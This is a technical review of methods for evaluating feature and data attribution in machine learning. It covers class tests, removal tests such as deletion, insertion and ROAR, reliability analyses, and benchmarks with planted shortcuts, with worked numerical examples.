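Influence functions might pick the same images every time because those images matter, or because the approximation is poor for deep networks. The class tests give the same low score in both cases, and only an intervention such as retraining can show which is true. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers first trained the models on the full training set, then continued training on 5,000 of its images and scored only those, so the images most responsible for a prediction may not have been among the candidates.

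Hanawa and colleagues use the randomization test to assess faithfulness and the two class tests to assess plausibility. They defend the class tests first by citing algorithm aversion, the finding that people tend to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. If users are told that an image is a cat because it resembles a dog, they will think the model has made an error and may ignore its predictions, even accurate ones. This worry is reasonable, but the paper didn't test it on users.

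They defend the subclass test in a similar way. Some people would accept a frog as an explanation of why a cat is an animal, but others group things differently, and only another cat will convince everyone. They assign the classes at random so that no particular grouping favours one method.

Requiring explanations to convince everyone can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a model puts images in class A because they have a green background. For an image of a cat on a lawn, the most faithful explanation might be a training image of a frog on grass, which would fail the subclass test. An image of another cat would pass the test but hide the model's reliance on the background.

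Hanawa and colleagues accept that the test makes no sense if the model ignores subclasses, so they plotted the models' hidden activations to see whether the subclasses form clusters. The clusters were fairly clear for MNIST and one of the text datasets, but vague for CIFAR-10 and the other text dataset. The low subclass scores on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to the models. Even clear clusters would show only that a network represents the difference between cats and frogs, which it may not have used for its prediction.

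Some evidence suggests that influence correlates with resemblance for images. In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) scored training images by their similarity to the test image in the feature space of a separate network trained on unlabeled images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this matched or beat leading attribution methods with a fraction of the compute. They conclude that visually similar training images affect a prediction most. If that holds generally, resemblance is a good guess at influence, but it still shouldn't be a requirement, because a test that demands it will penalize an accurate method when the guess is wrong.

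A method can also do well on all three tests without estimating influence. WeightNoise, the hypothetical method that seeds a random number generator with the model's weights, could give each training example a random score. It could then find the training example with the predicted label whose input is closest to the test item, and rank it first. The two rankings in the randomization test would still be almost unrelated, since only one or two examples out of thousands would have moved. The class score would be 1. The subclass score would be at least as high as that of the distance between inputs, because whenever the nearest example overall has the right subclass, it also has the predicted label, so WeightNoise would rank it first too. The subclass score would therefore average at least 0.644, over twice the score of influence functions.

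### The wider set of tests in quanda

The toolkit by Bareeva and colleagues includes all three of these tests, and two others that bear on the same problem. One is top-k cardinality, which they credit to a 2020 paper by Barshan and colleagues. It measures how much the explanations vary from one test item to the next. For each of n test items, take the set T of the k highest-scoring training examples, then count the different examples in all the sets together:

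top-k cardinality = |T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ| / (n · k)

With 100 test images and k = 5, a method could pick up to 500 different examples. If it picks the same five every time, it scores 5/500 = 0.01. This score would identify the dot-product methods that kept choosing the same few images, and computing it requires no labels.

A higher value counts as better, but even random scores do extremely well. 500 random picks from 100,000 training images would include about 499 different ones, for a score of 0.998. A faithful method could score much lower if a few training examples affected many predictions, or if many of the test images were alike. Top-k cardinality is therefore useful for detecting explanations that hardly depend on the input, but a poor way to rank methods that depend on it.

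In the mixed-dataset test, which Bareeva and colleagues credit to Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), the evaluator adds a small group of examples to a large training set that looks very different from them, and gives them all one label from the main dataset. In quanda's experiment, these were 200 sketches of pandas labelled "basketball". If the trained model labels a new panda sketch "basketball", it almost certainly learned this from the 200 sketches, since a panda sketch looks nothing like a photograph of a basketball. A good attribution method should therefore rank those sketches above all other training images.

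The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. At each place in the ranking, precision is the share of images up to that point that are sketches, and recall is the share of all the sketches found by then. The area is 1 if the 200 sketches take the first 200 places. For a random ranking of 100,000 images, it would be about 0.002.

This is much stronger evidence than a class test, because the evaluator knows where the model's behaviour came from. However, the evaluator knows this only for the sketches as a group. A method that perfectly estimated the effect of removing a single sketch could give each one a low rank, as with two copies of the same photograph.

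### One model with several planted features

Bareeva and colleagues built several of these tests into a single copy of Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. Besides adding the panda sketches, they merged all the cat classes into one and all the dog classes into another for the subclass test. They also put a yellow box on 20% of the pomegranate images to see whether methods can trace predictions that rely on the box. A ResNet-18 network they fine-tuned on the altered dataset reached 56% accuracy. A second network, for detecting mislabelled examples, reached 43% on a copy with 30% of the labels wrong. They compared four attribution methods with random scores.

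Sharing one model saves training time and lets evaluators compare methods on several tests under the same conditions, but a quirk of that model's training run can affect several results. Hanawa and colleagues instead trained new models for each of their ten repetitions.

The subclass test also changed. In the original, a class might contain both cats and trucks, which any method that responded to image content could separate. In the Tiny ImageNet version, a method has to tell one kind of cat from another. This is closer to how real classes are divided, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model may treat the different kinds alike.

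Bareeva and colleagues warn that their results may underestimate some methods because they tested simplified versions. They ran TRAK on one trained model instead of several, because quanda explains a single model. For TracIn and influence functions, they used only the last layer's parameters to save time, which leaves out the rest of the network.

### Where the tests belong

Different sources classify the same tests differently. Hanawa and colleagues treat the class tests as minimal requirements for plausibility, while quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* lists predicting the model's decision from its attributions as a downstream task. But nobody needs an attribution method for this, since the model already gives its decision. The class tests are heuristics, because they check a property that a good explanation is supposed to have.

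Bareeva and colleagues list the mixed-dataset test as a heuristic, although it has a planted answer. They count the yellow-box test as a downstream task, but the two tests are built in almost the same way and use the same score. Both plant a distinctive group of training examples with one label, then check whether those examples rank first for predictions that depend on them.

The reason is that quanda reserves "ground truth" for the quantity that a method is meant to estimate, such as the effect of retraining without certain examples. The definition is defensible, but it groups one of the toolkit's best-founded tests with top-k cardinality, on which random attribution scores get a nearly perfect result. The label "heuristic" is therefore a poor guide to how much a result is worth. It is more useful to ask under what conditions a good method would fail. It would fail the class test if an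 example from another class had the most influence. It would fail the mixed-dataset test only if the model had learned to call panda sketches basketballs from something other than the planted sketches, or if the method measured the effect of removing those sketches one at a time.

### Later uses of the class tests

Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) used both class tests in *DualView* to evaluate a new attribution method that replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine. This classifier's output is a weighted sum of similarities to certain training examples, and each term is one example's attribution. Their expanded version, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2025), calls the method DualDA and the class tests "sanity checks".

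The expanded version also uses a different score, the share of the top five examples that match, where the original test counts only the top example. If the top example is wrong and the next four are right, the method fails the original test for that item but scores 0.8 on the expanded one. Its subclass test merges pairs of dissimilar classes instead of dividing all classes between two groups. Results from the different versions therefore aren't directly comparable.

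On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, DualDA got a perfect score on the class test. As with gradient cosine, the formula goes a long way towards guaranteeing this. The attribution of a training example is

λ · f(train) · f(test)

where f is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer. The weight λ is positive or zero if the example belongs to the predicted class, and negative or zero otherwise. The network in this experiment was a ResNet-50, whose last hidden activations are never negative. An example from another class therefore can't get a positive score, however well or badly the method reflects influence. The subclass test is more informative, because the formula doesn't contain the answer. No method scored above 0.8 on it, and DualDA's own result ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 depending on a setting that controls how many training examples get nonzero scores.

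Yolcu and colleagues report that most of the methods scored below 0.2 on the class test. The exceptions they name are DualDA, TracIn, one version of influence functions and a method called Representer Points. Gradient cosine isn't among them, although it averaged 0.996 in the original study. Its low score may be due to compression rather than the method itself, because Yolcu and colleagues used random projection to reduce the gradients of a network with over 25 million parameters to 128 numbers. For two unrelated gradients, this gives the cosine a random error of about 1/√128, or 0.09. Among 10,000 unrelated training examples, the largest error would typically be about 0.34, enough for an unrelated example to outrank one with a real but modest similarity.

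The experiment also shows a drawback of dividing out gradient lengths. To find mislabelled examples, researchers often rank training examples by their influence on themselves. Gradient cosine gives every example a self-influence of 1, so Yolcu and colleagues couldn't score the method on that task. Gradient length makes it harder to find similar examples, but it helps identify examples that the model fits badly.

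## Removing parts of the input

If a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, covering the water should lower its score for "ship" more than covering the hull. In a removal test, the evaluator applies this idea by removing the inputs with the highest attribution scores and measuring how the model's output changes. Binder and colleagues, for example, blurred the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs. Unlike the class tests, removal tests don't assume that a good explanation resembles the thing it explains. But the evaluator has to choose a value to replace the removed inputs, and that choice can determine which method ranks highest.

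### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two best-known versions. Deletion replaces pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each test produces a curve, and the result is the area under it. If fₖ is the probability after k of n steps, then

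area = (1/n) Σₖ (fₖ₋₁ + fₖ)/2

where k runs from 1 to n. A small area is good for deletion, because the probability fell early, and a large area is good for insertion. An older measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drop from the original output, so a high value is good.

The two tests can give conflicting results even for a tiny model. Suppose a model estimates the probability that the film review "Not bad, fun cast" is positive. It starts at 0.1 and adds 0.5 if "not" and "bad" are both present, 0.3 for "fun" and 0.1 for "cast". One attribution method ranks the words not, bad, fun, cast, which keeps "not bad" together, while another splits it by ranking them not, fun, cast, bad.

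| Test and ranking | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, phrase together | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| Deletion, phrase split | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Insertion, phrase together | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| Insertion, phrase split | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.39 |

Splitting the phrase is better for deletion, because removing "bad" changes nothing once "not" is gone. But for insertion it is better to keep the phrase together, because the model adds the 0.5 only when both words have been restored.

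Similarly, for images, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a few regions, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, which restore useful secondary information early. The paper uses this to explain why its own method does best at deletion, while RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed alongside the tests, does best at insertion.

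Some researchers combine the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference and proposes a method that optimizes the two areas directly, so the method should do well on the test. It suits users who want to know which pixels change the output fastest under this kind of removal, but doing well on the test doesn't make the method's scores right for other purposes.

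### Comparing scores with measured effects

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores, while other tests also use their sizes. The simplest of these removes each input on its own, records the drop in output, and computes the Pearson correlation between scores and drops. In the review, the drops are 0.5 for "not", 0.5 for "bad", 0.3 for "fun" and 0.1 for "cast", so a method that assigns these values as scores gets a correlation of 1. However, removing inputs one at a time can miss redundant ones. If the model needed either of two words but not both, removing one would have no effect, and the correct score for both under this test would be zero.

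Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, apply this correlation and a deletion test to three attribution methods on 32 tabular datasets. They conclude that the quality of explanations depends mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features, and not always on how well the model predicts. One of the methods, Feature Ablation, scores each feature by removing it and recording the change in output. If the method and the test use the same replacement value, they perform the same calculation, so a perfect result is not evidence of the method's other merits.

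Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, treats the scores as predictions of how the output will change:

infidelity = E[(φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of scores, I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over many such changes. Low values are good. For the review, each word has the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. The scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 exactly predict the effect of removing any one word. But they predict a drop of 1.0 when "not" and "bad" are removed together. The actual drop is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. Scores of 0.25 each for "not" and "bad" correctly predict the drop for the pair, but give a squared error of 0.0625 when only one of the two words is removed.

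The evaluator chooses how to draw I, and so decides which of these errors count. The paper shows that many existing attribution methods minimize infidelity, each for a different choice of I, and presents this as unifying them. But this result also means that low infidelity supports a method only for the changes the evaluator tried.

ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for language models by DeYoung and colleagues, adds two tests of a rationale, a set of words that supposedly explains the answer. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the evaluator deletes the rationale, and sufficiency is the drop when the evaluator deletes everything else. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For attribution methods, the rationale is usually the few words with the highest scores. The top two words of the review are "not" and "bad" if the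 ranking keeps the phrase together, and "not" and "fun" if it splits the phrase.

| Top two words | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| not, fun | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each pair does better on one of the tests. DeYoung and colleagues also average over rationales of different lengths, from the top 1% to the top 50% of words, which makes the result less dependent on one cut-off but doesn't remove this conflict. Newer versions use the scores instead of a cut-off. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the comparison may then be unfair because methods may remove different amounts of information. It corrects for the expected loss of information.

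### A real measurement of a chosen intervention

Removal tests are hard to classify as ground truth evaluations, downstream tasks or heuristics. The drop in output is a real measurement of the model's behaviour, but it is ground truth only for scores that are meant to predict the effect of replacing the input in the same way as the test. For example, covering pixels with grey is a ground truth test of an occlusion method that also covers them with grey. The same test is a heuristic for the plain gradient, which is meant to show only how the output responds to tiny changes. Removing a training example is less ambiguous, since a researcher can train without it and put nothing in its place.

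The replacement value can favour one meaning of importance over another. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) proves this for linear models. If removed inputs are set to zero, the best deletion order follows weight times input, so gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are both optimal. If random noise is added to the inputs instead, the best order depends only on the weights, and the paper concludes that the plain gradient is optimal. However, the noise in the proof lies between 0 and 1, so it raises the output wherever a weight is positive, and the best order is actually the reverse of the gradient's. The paper's conclusion holds for noise that lowers the inputs on average.

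In the model of the two investments, methods that report contribution score well on deletion when the replacement value is zero. If deletion instead uses random noise that lowers each investment by half a unit on average, the prediction drops by an average of 0.525 for the first investment and 5 for the second, so methods that report sensitivity score well.

### Choosing the replacement

Petsiuk and colleagues use different replacements for their two tests. For insertion, they start from a blurred image, because restoring pixels to a plain background creates sharp edges that can act as false evidence. An oval patch, for example, might lead the model to predict "balloon". For deletion, they use a constant grey, because a good classifier can often recognise a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both reasons are sensible, but they concern what affects classifiers, and another evaluator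 could reasonably choose differently.

Picard and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They applied over 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and computed deletion scores with 11 replacements, including constant colours, random noise, local averages and altered spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, both for this model and for a vision transformer. An author who tried several replacements could therefore report whichever one favoured a new method.

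Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet, but this may be because insertion measures something other than faithfulness. Picard and colleagues assessed how unnatural the altered images were by comparing the network's internal activations for each image with those for the closest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training set, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, so they argue, plausibly, that it mostly rewards methods that quickly produce something the network can recognise.

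A good replacement for the removed part of an image should remove information and keep the image natural, but the ones Picard and colleagues tried traded one property for the other. They also found that networks confidently assign a class to many images made only of replacement values, so a grey square that looks empty to a person may still be evidence for something to a network.

A generative model can fill the removed region with realistic content, but this can restore the evidence that was removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, the evaluator removes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct map fails the test. Picard and colleagues instead construct an image for each network that brings the activations before its last layer as close to zero as possible,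 and take replacement pixels from it. This gave a better balance between the two properties, but the replacement differs from model to model. An earlier study had proposed subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area as a remedy, but Picard and colleagues found that the resulting rankings still depended on the replacement.

Recent evaluations have mostly responded by being cautious rather than by adopting a standard procedure. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports results for two ways of replacing the removed input. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter et al. (2026) study classifiers of tumour scans and treat removal tests as complementary evidence that holds only for the chosen procedure.

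### Retraining on the altered images

Removing pixels can lower a model's accuracy just because the model has never seen such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

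Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new models. The evaluator computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels, and trains a network from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the method. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each altered dataset to allow for random variation.

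The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, on three datasets and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over noisy copies of each image, didn't help with 15 copies. But two variants did far better than random choice. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Squaring the scores without using noisy copies, which makes large negative scores count as important, raised the three basic methods slightly above random. Their poor results therefore partly reflect how the test ranks signed scores.

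Retraining produces a different network from the one the maps were meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been unimportant, or other pixels may carry the same information. They suggest testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once all the pixels carrying that information are removed.

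This defence is weak for a model that relies on a shortcut. If a network recognises ships by the water and a faithful map leads the evaluator to remove the water, the new network can learn to recognise them by their hulls instead. Its accuracy then stays high, and the faithful map scores badly.

Hooker and colleagues' artificial example shows the same gap between model and data. It has 16 features that all contain shared random noise, but only four carry a signal about the label. The worst possible ranking, they say, puts the other 12 first. Removing these without retraining lowers accuracy quickly, while ROAR shows no loss until 75% of the features are gone. A linear model trained on such data will generally use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so the drop without retraining reflects the original model's real dependence on them. Both results are correct, because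 ROAR tests which features the task requires and deletion without retraining tests which ones the model used. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution for images, argues more generally that ROAR reveals more about the key features of a dataset than about a particular model.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels, a clue the original network never had. If a map always highlights the bird, for example, the removed pixels form its silhouette. A later variant, remove and debias (ROAD), is designed to reduce this leakage of information.

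In either version, a map can score well for reasons unrelated to the model. The clearest evidence in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) comes from comparing two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of bird species. A network retrained on images missing half their pixels, scattered at random, still reached 71% accuracy, but one retrained on images missing a random rectangle of the same size reached only 28%. ROAR would therefore rate random rectangles as a much better explanation than random pixels, although neither depends on the network.

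Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps with a standard filter. This improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, methods and levels of removal, and the ROAD result in 78. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the model. They also prove that ROAR can reward a loss of information, using an example where the label equals the first of two random bits. A map that marks one bit or the other, depending on the model, gets a worse result than a processed map that always marks the first bit and so contains no information about the model.

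However, a change can make an explanation more accurate without adding information, just as reversing a completely backwards ranking makes it correct. Blurring might make a noisy map more accurate in this way, and the paper that introduced infidelity found that the right amount of smoothing can reduce infidelity. The 81 comparisons therefore don't prove that the blurred maps were worse explanations. The random rectangles are stronger evidence, because they show that a large drop after retraining need not mean that the method found what the original network used.

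### Do the tests give consistent results?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed measures of reliability from psychological testing. They trained one network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and evaluated four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. They used two metrics. The first was AOPC, removing up to 100 pixels, and the second was the correlation between a pixel's attribution score and the effect of removing that pixel alone, estimated from 100 pixel positions. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. They left out ROAR because it can evaluate only a method as a whole, not an individual map.

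Which method scored best on AOPC depended on what replaced the removed pixels. Gradient × input did best with the average colour, and SHAP, a method based on game theory, did best with random colours. The ranking reversed when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first, with the edge detector among the best methods and gradient × input last. This version resembles insertion run backwards, and a small drop in the model's output is good because the important pixels are still there.

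Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. The first is that edge detectors give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. The second is that gradient × input and SHAP produce negative scores, so the test first removes pixels that supposedly count against the predicted class. Removing them should raise the class's probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could hardly rise on those. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, the methods with negative scores did better than random.

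To measure agreement across images, the researchers ranked the methods separately for each image and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

This measure of agreement is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for AOPC with the average colour, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. With random colours, the value for AOPC was 0.22 with the edge detector and 0.13 without it. The value for single-pixel correlation never exceeded 0.18.

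A low alpha means that the methods' average scores don't reliably predict which method will do best on the next image. It doesn't prove that the measurements are noisy, because one method may really explain images of frogs better and another images of ships. Such differences matter little to a developer choosing a default method, but they matter to a doctor who has to rely on one map of one scan.

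The tests also disagreed with each other. Across images, the Spearman correlation between AOPC and the single-pixel correlation ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the absolute gradient. Two versions of AOPC that used different replacements for the removed pixels had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77. The values for removing the highest-scoring pixels first and the lowest-scoring pixels first had correlations of up to 0.77, which is a disagreement because a large drop is good in the first case and bad in the second. This is probably because some images are easy to disrupt whichever pixels the evaluator removes.

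Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one small network and that other models may give better results. They recommend that researchers repeat the checks on their own models and data, and use several tests instead of one.

### Why the criteria rank explanations differently

More data wouldn't resolve every disagreement between metrics. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation first, even if all three are measured perfectly. Their example is a model with four binary features that outputs 20 when all are on. Switching off only feature 1 lowers the output by 12, and switching off only feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively.

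Because of interactions, pairs behave differently. The output is 1 when only features 1 and 2 are on, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Three sets of scores then give these results:

| Scores for features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
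| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity is measured here by removing one feature at a time, so scores that equal the resulting drops have no error. But features 1 and 2 are almost useless without the others, so they have the worst sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 causes the largest drop because it leaves only features 1 and 2.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices. The *comparison* is the set of altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The *assessment* is the rule for what counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large drop, a small drop or a correct prediction of the drop. The *aggregation* combines the assessments, usually by averaging them and sometimes by computing a correlation. They rewrite eight criteria in these terms, and each rewritten criterion ranks explanations in the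 same order as the original. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, differ only in the comparison, because comprehensiveness removes a single set of inputs while AOPC removes a growing series of sets. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme, because it changes the model as well as the input.

They conclude that faithfulness alone is not enough. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of scores could mean that the prediction depends on the top features, that these features are enough for the prediction, or that the scores predict particular changes. An evaluator has to decide how users will interpret the scores before choosing a test.

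This makes some of the low correlations that Tomsett and colleagues found less troubling. Removing the most important pixels tests whether the prediction depends on them, while removing the least important tests whether the rest are enough, and a method can be right about one and wrong about the other. The difference in results between replacing pixels with average colours and with random ones is more troubling, since few users of a saliency map have either in mind. Shanklin and colleagues say it depends on the setting whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim being tested or a source of measurement error.

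### The reasons in a credit notice

American law requires lenders who deny a credit application to state the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in score among factors such as late payments. To calculate each factor's share, it switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's and averages the factor's effect on the score over all possible orders. The denial notice names the factors with the largest shares.

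The reference profile is another replacement value, but here we can use the purpose of the notice to help choose it. The notice should explain why the applicant was denied rather than approved, and help people see where they fell short. This favours a reference just above the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows one, although its published illustration uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. Official guidance accepts comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but also with the average of all applicants, so the law permits a reference just above the threshold without requiring it.

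The setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions between factors. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

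Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both would get a score of zero and the notice might mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases. They ask anyone who uses the bank's ranking to explain why dividing up joint effects should decide which reasons an applicant sees.

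## Building models and data with a known answer

When removal tests rank attribution methods differently, a known answer could resolve the disagreement. Researchers can create one by planting a cue in the training data, setting a network's weights by hand, or training a network to follow a known internal circuit. These approaches offer different guarantees, and all of them take more work than asking people which inputs are important.

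### Why human annotations are the wrong answer key

SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, has human sentiment labels for single words as well as whole sentences. Researchers have often scored attribution methods by how well their results match such labels. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reject this practice, as Jacovi and Goldberg did, and add an experiment showing how differently from people a model can work. They trained BERT, a language model, on a reading test in which each item has a document, a question and a list of possible answers. It got 65.7% right. When they replaced the questions with empty text, the model still gave the same answer on 64.0% of the items, and on most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

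A person marking the important words would surely mark the question. For many of these items, a faithful attribution would give the question little weight, so it would agree poorly with the human marks.

Ju and colleagues accept that a match between attributions and annotations has some value. Most attribution methods don't use the annotations, so the agreement may come from the model. But it can also come from the input alone. An edge detector, for example, can outline a bird without using the model.

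### Planting words in a text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) add a shortcut to real data so that the answer is known. They take some of the training texts, insert made-up words, set the label according to those words, and add the resulting examples to the dataset, making it 20% larger. In the simplest version, one word decides the label. In a second version, that word counts only if another inserted word is also present, and in a third, the order of two words decides the label.

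Before they score any attribution method, they check that the model uses the shortcut by testing it on texts that all contain the shortcut. The model trained on the mixed data must classify almost all of these texts correctly, and a model trained on the original data must do no better than chance. In the experiments, the first kind of model always scored at least 99.7%, and the second scored 50%. Together, these results show that only the planted words allowed the model to predict the labels.

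The score is precision, the share of the top one or two ranked words that were planted. The results for IMDB, a set of long film reviews, are typical. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
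| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. The plain gradient was the best of the four methods for BERT but found only about half of the planted word pairs for the LSTM. A perfect result on the one-word shortcut is also weak evidence that a method will find the two-word shortcuts.

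Implementation details mattered as much as the choice of method. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which the evaluator must reduce to one score. The results above used the list's Euclidean length (L2 norm). Using the mean instead, which lets positive and negative entries cancel, gave precisions of only 0.34 to 0.46 for BERT. Bastings and colleagues point out that another group had used the mean and reported that gradients were very poor at finding one-word shortcuts.

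The checks are weaker for the pairs than for single words. Every text in the special test set contains both planted words, so a model that ignored the context word would still score perfectly. The training data discourages this, because it also includes texts with only one of the words and an unrelated label. The LSTM probably did use both words of the ordered pair, since three methods found most of the planted words. Still, a precision of 0.5 could in principle mean that the model used one word and the method correctly found it. All the results come from a single training run per model.

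### Planting marks in images

A planted cue is the correct attribution only if the model relies on it, which it may not do even when the cue perfectly predicts the label. An earlier benchmark put dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the label, and treated the background as the correct attribution. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on those images and found that it did well with either the background or the animal alone. An attribution map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct.

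Their own benchmark removes the alternative by randomly assigning labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so nothing about the bird predicts the label. They then alter part of every image in one class, for example by blurring it, brightening it or adding a watermark. A model that ignores the alteration can expect to get no more than half of the images right, and its chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images is less than one in 10⁴³.

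The correct region must include every place where an alteration could appear. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a model may recognise the second class by the empty space at the top. Zhou and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks often counted attributions to this empty space as errors.

They trained 100 networks and tested five methods on the 70% that reached an accuracy of over 95%. Nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% inside a region that covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there. Methods often found a watermark when it was present, but not when its absence was the reason for the prediction. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, which makes it less useful for finding artefacts that are hard to see.

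The benchmark can also make the bird partly informative, for example by having each label keep its original value with probability 0.8. The bird alone then allows an accuracy of at most 0.8, while the alteration allows 1. Shapley values are one fair way to divide the credit. They average what each feature adds over the possible orders, as in the bank's procedure for credit notices. The alteration adds 0.5 to the accuracy of guessing when it comes first and at least 0.2 when it comes second, so its share is at least 0.35. The bird's share is at most (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15. The altered region should therefore get at least 70% of the attribution. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values. As the bird became more informative, SHAP moved credit away from watermarks as expected, but it did not do so for the other alterations.

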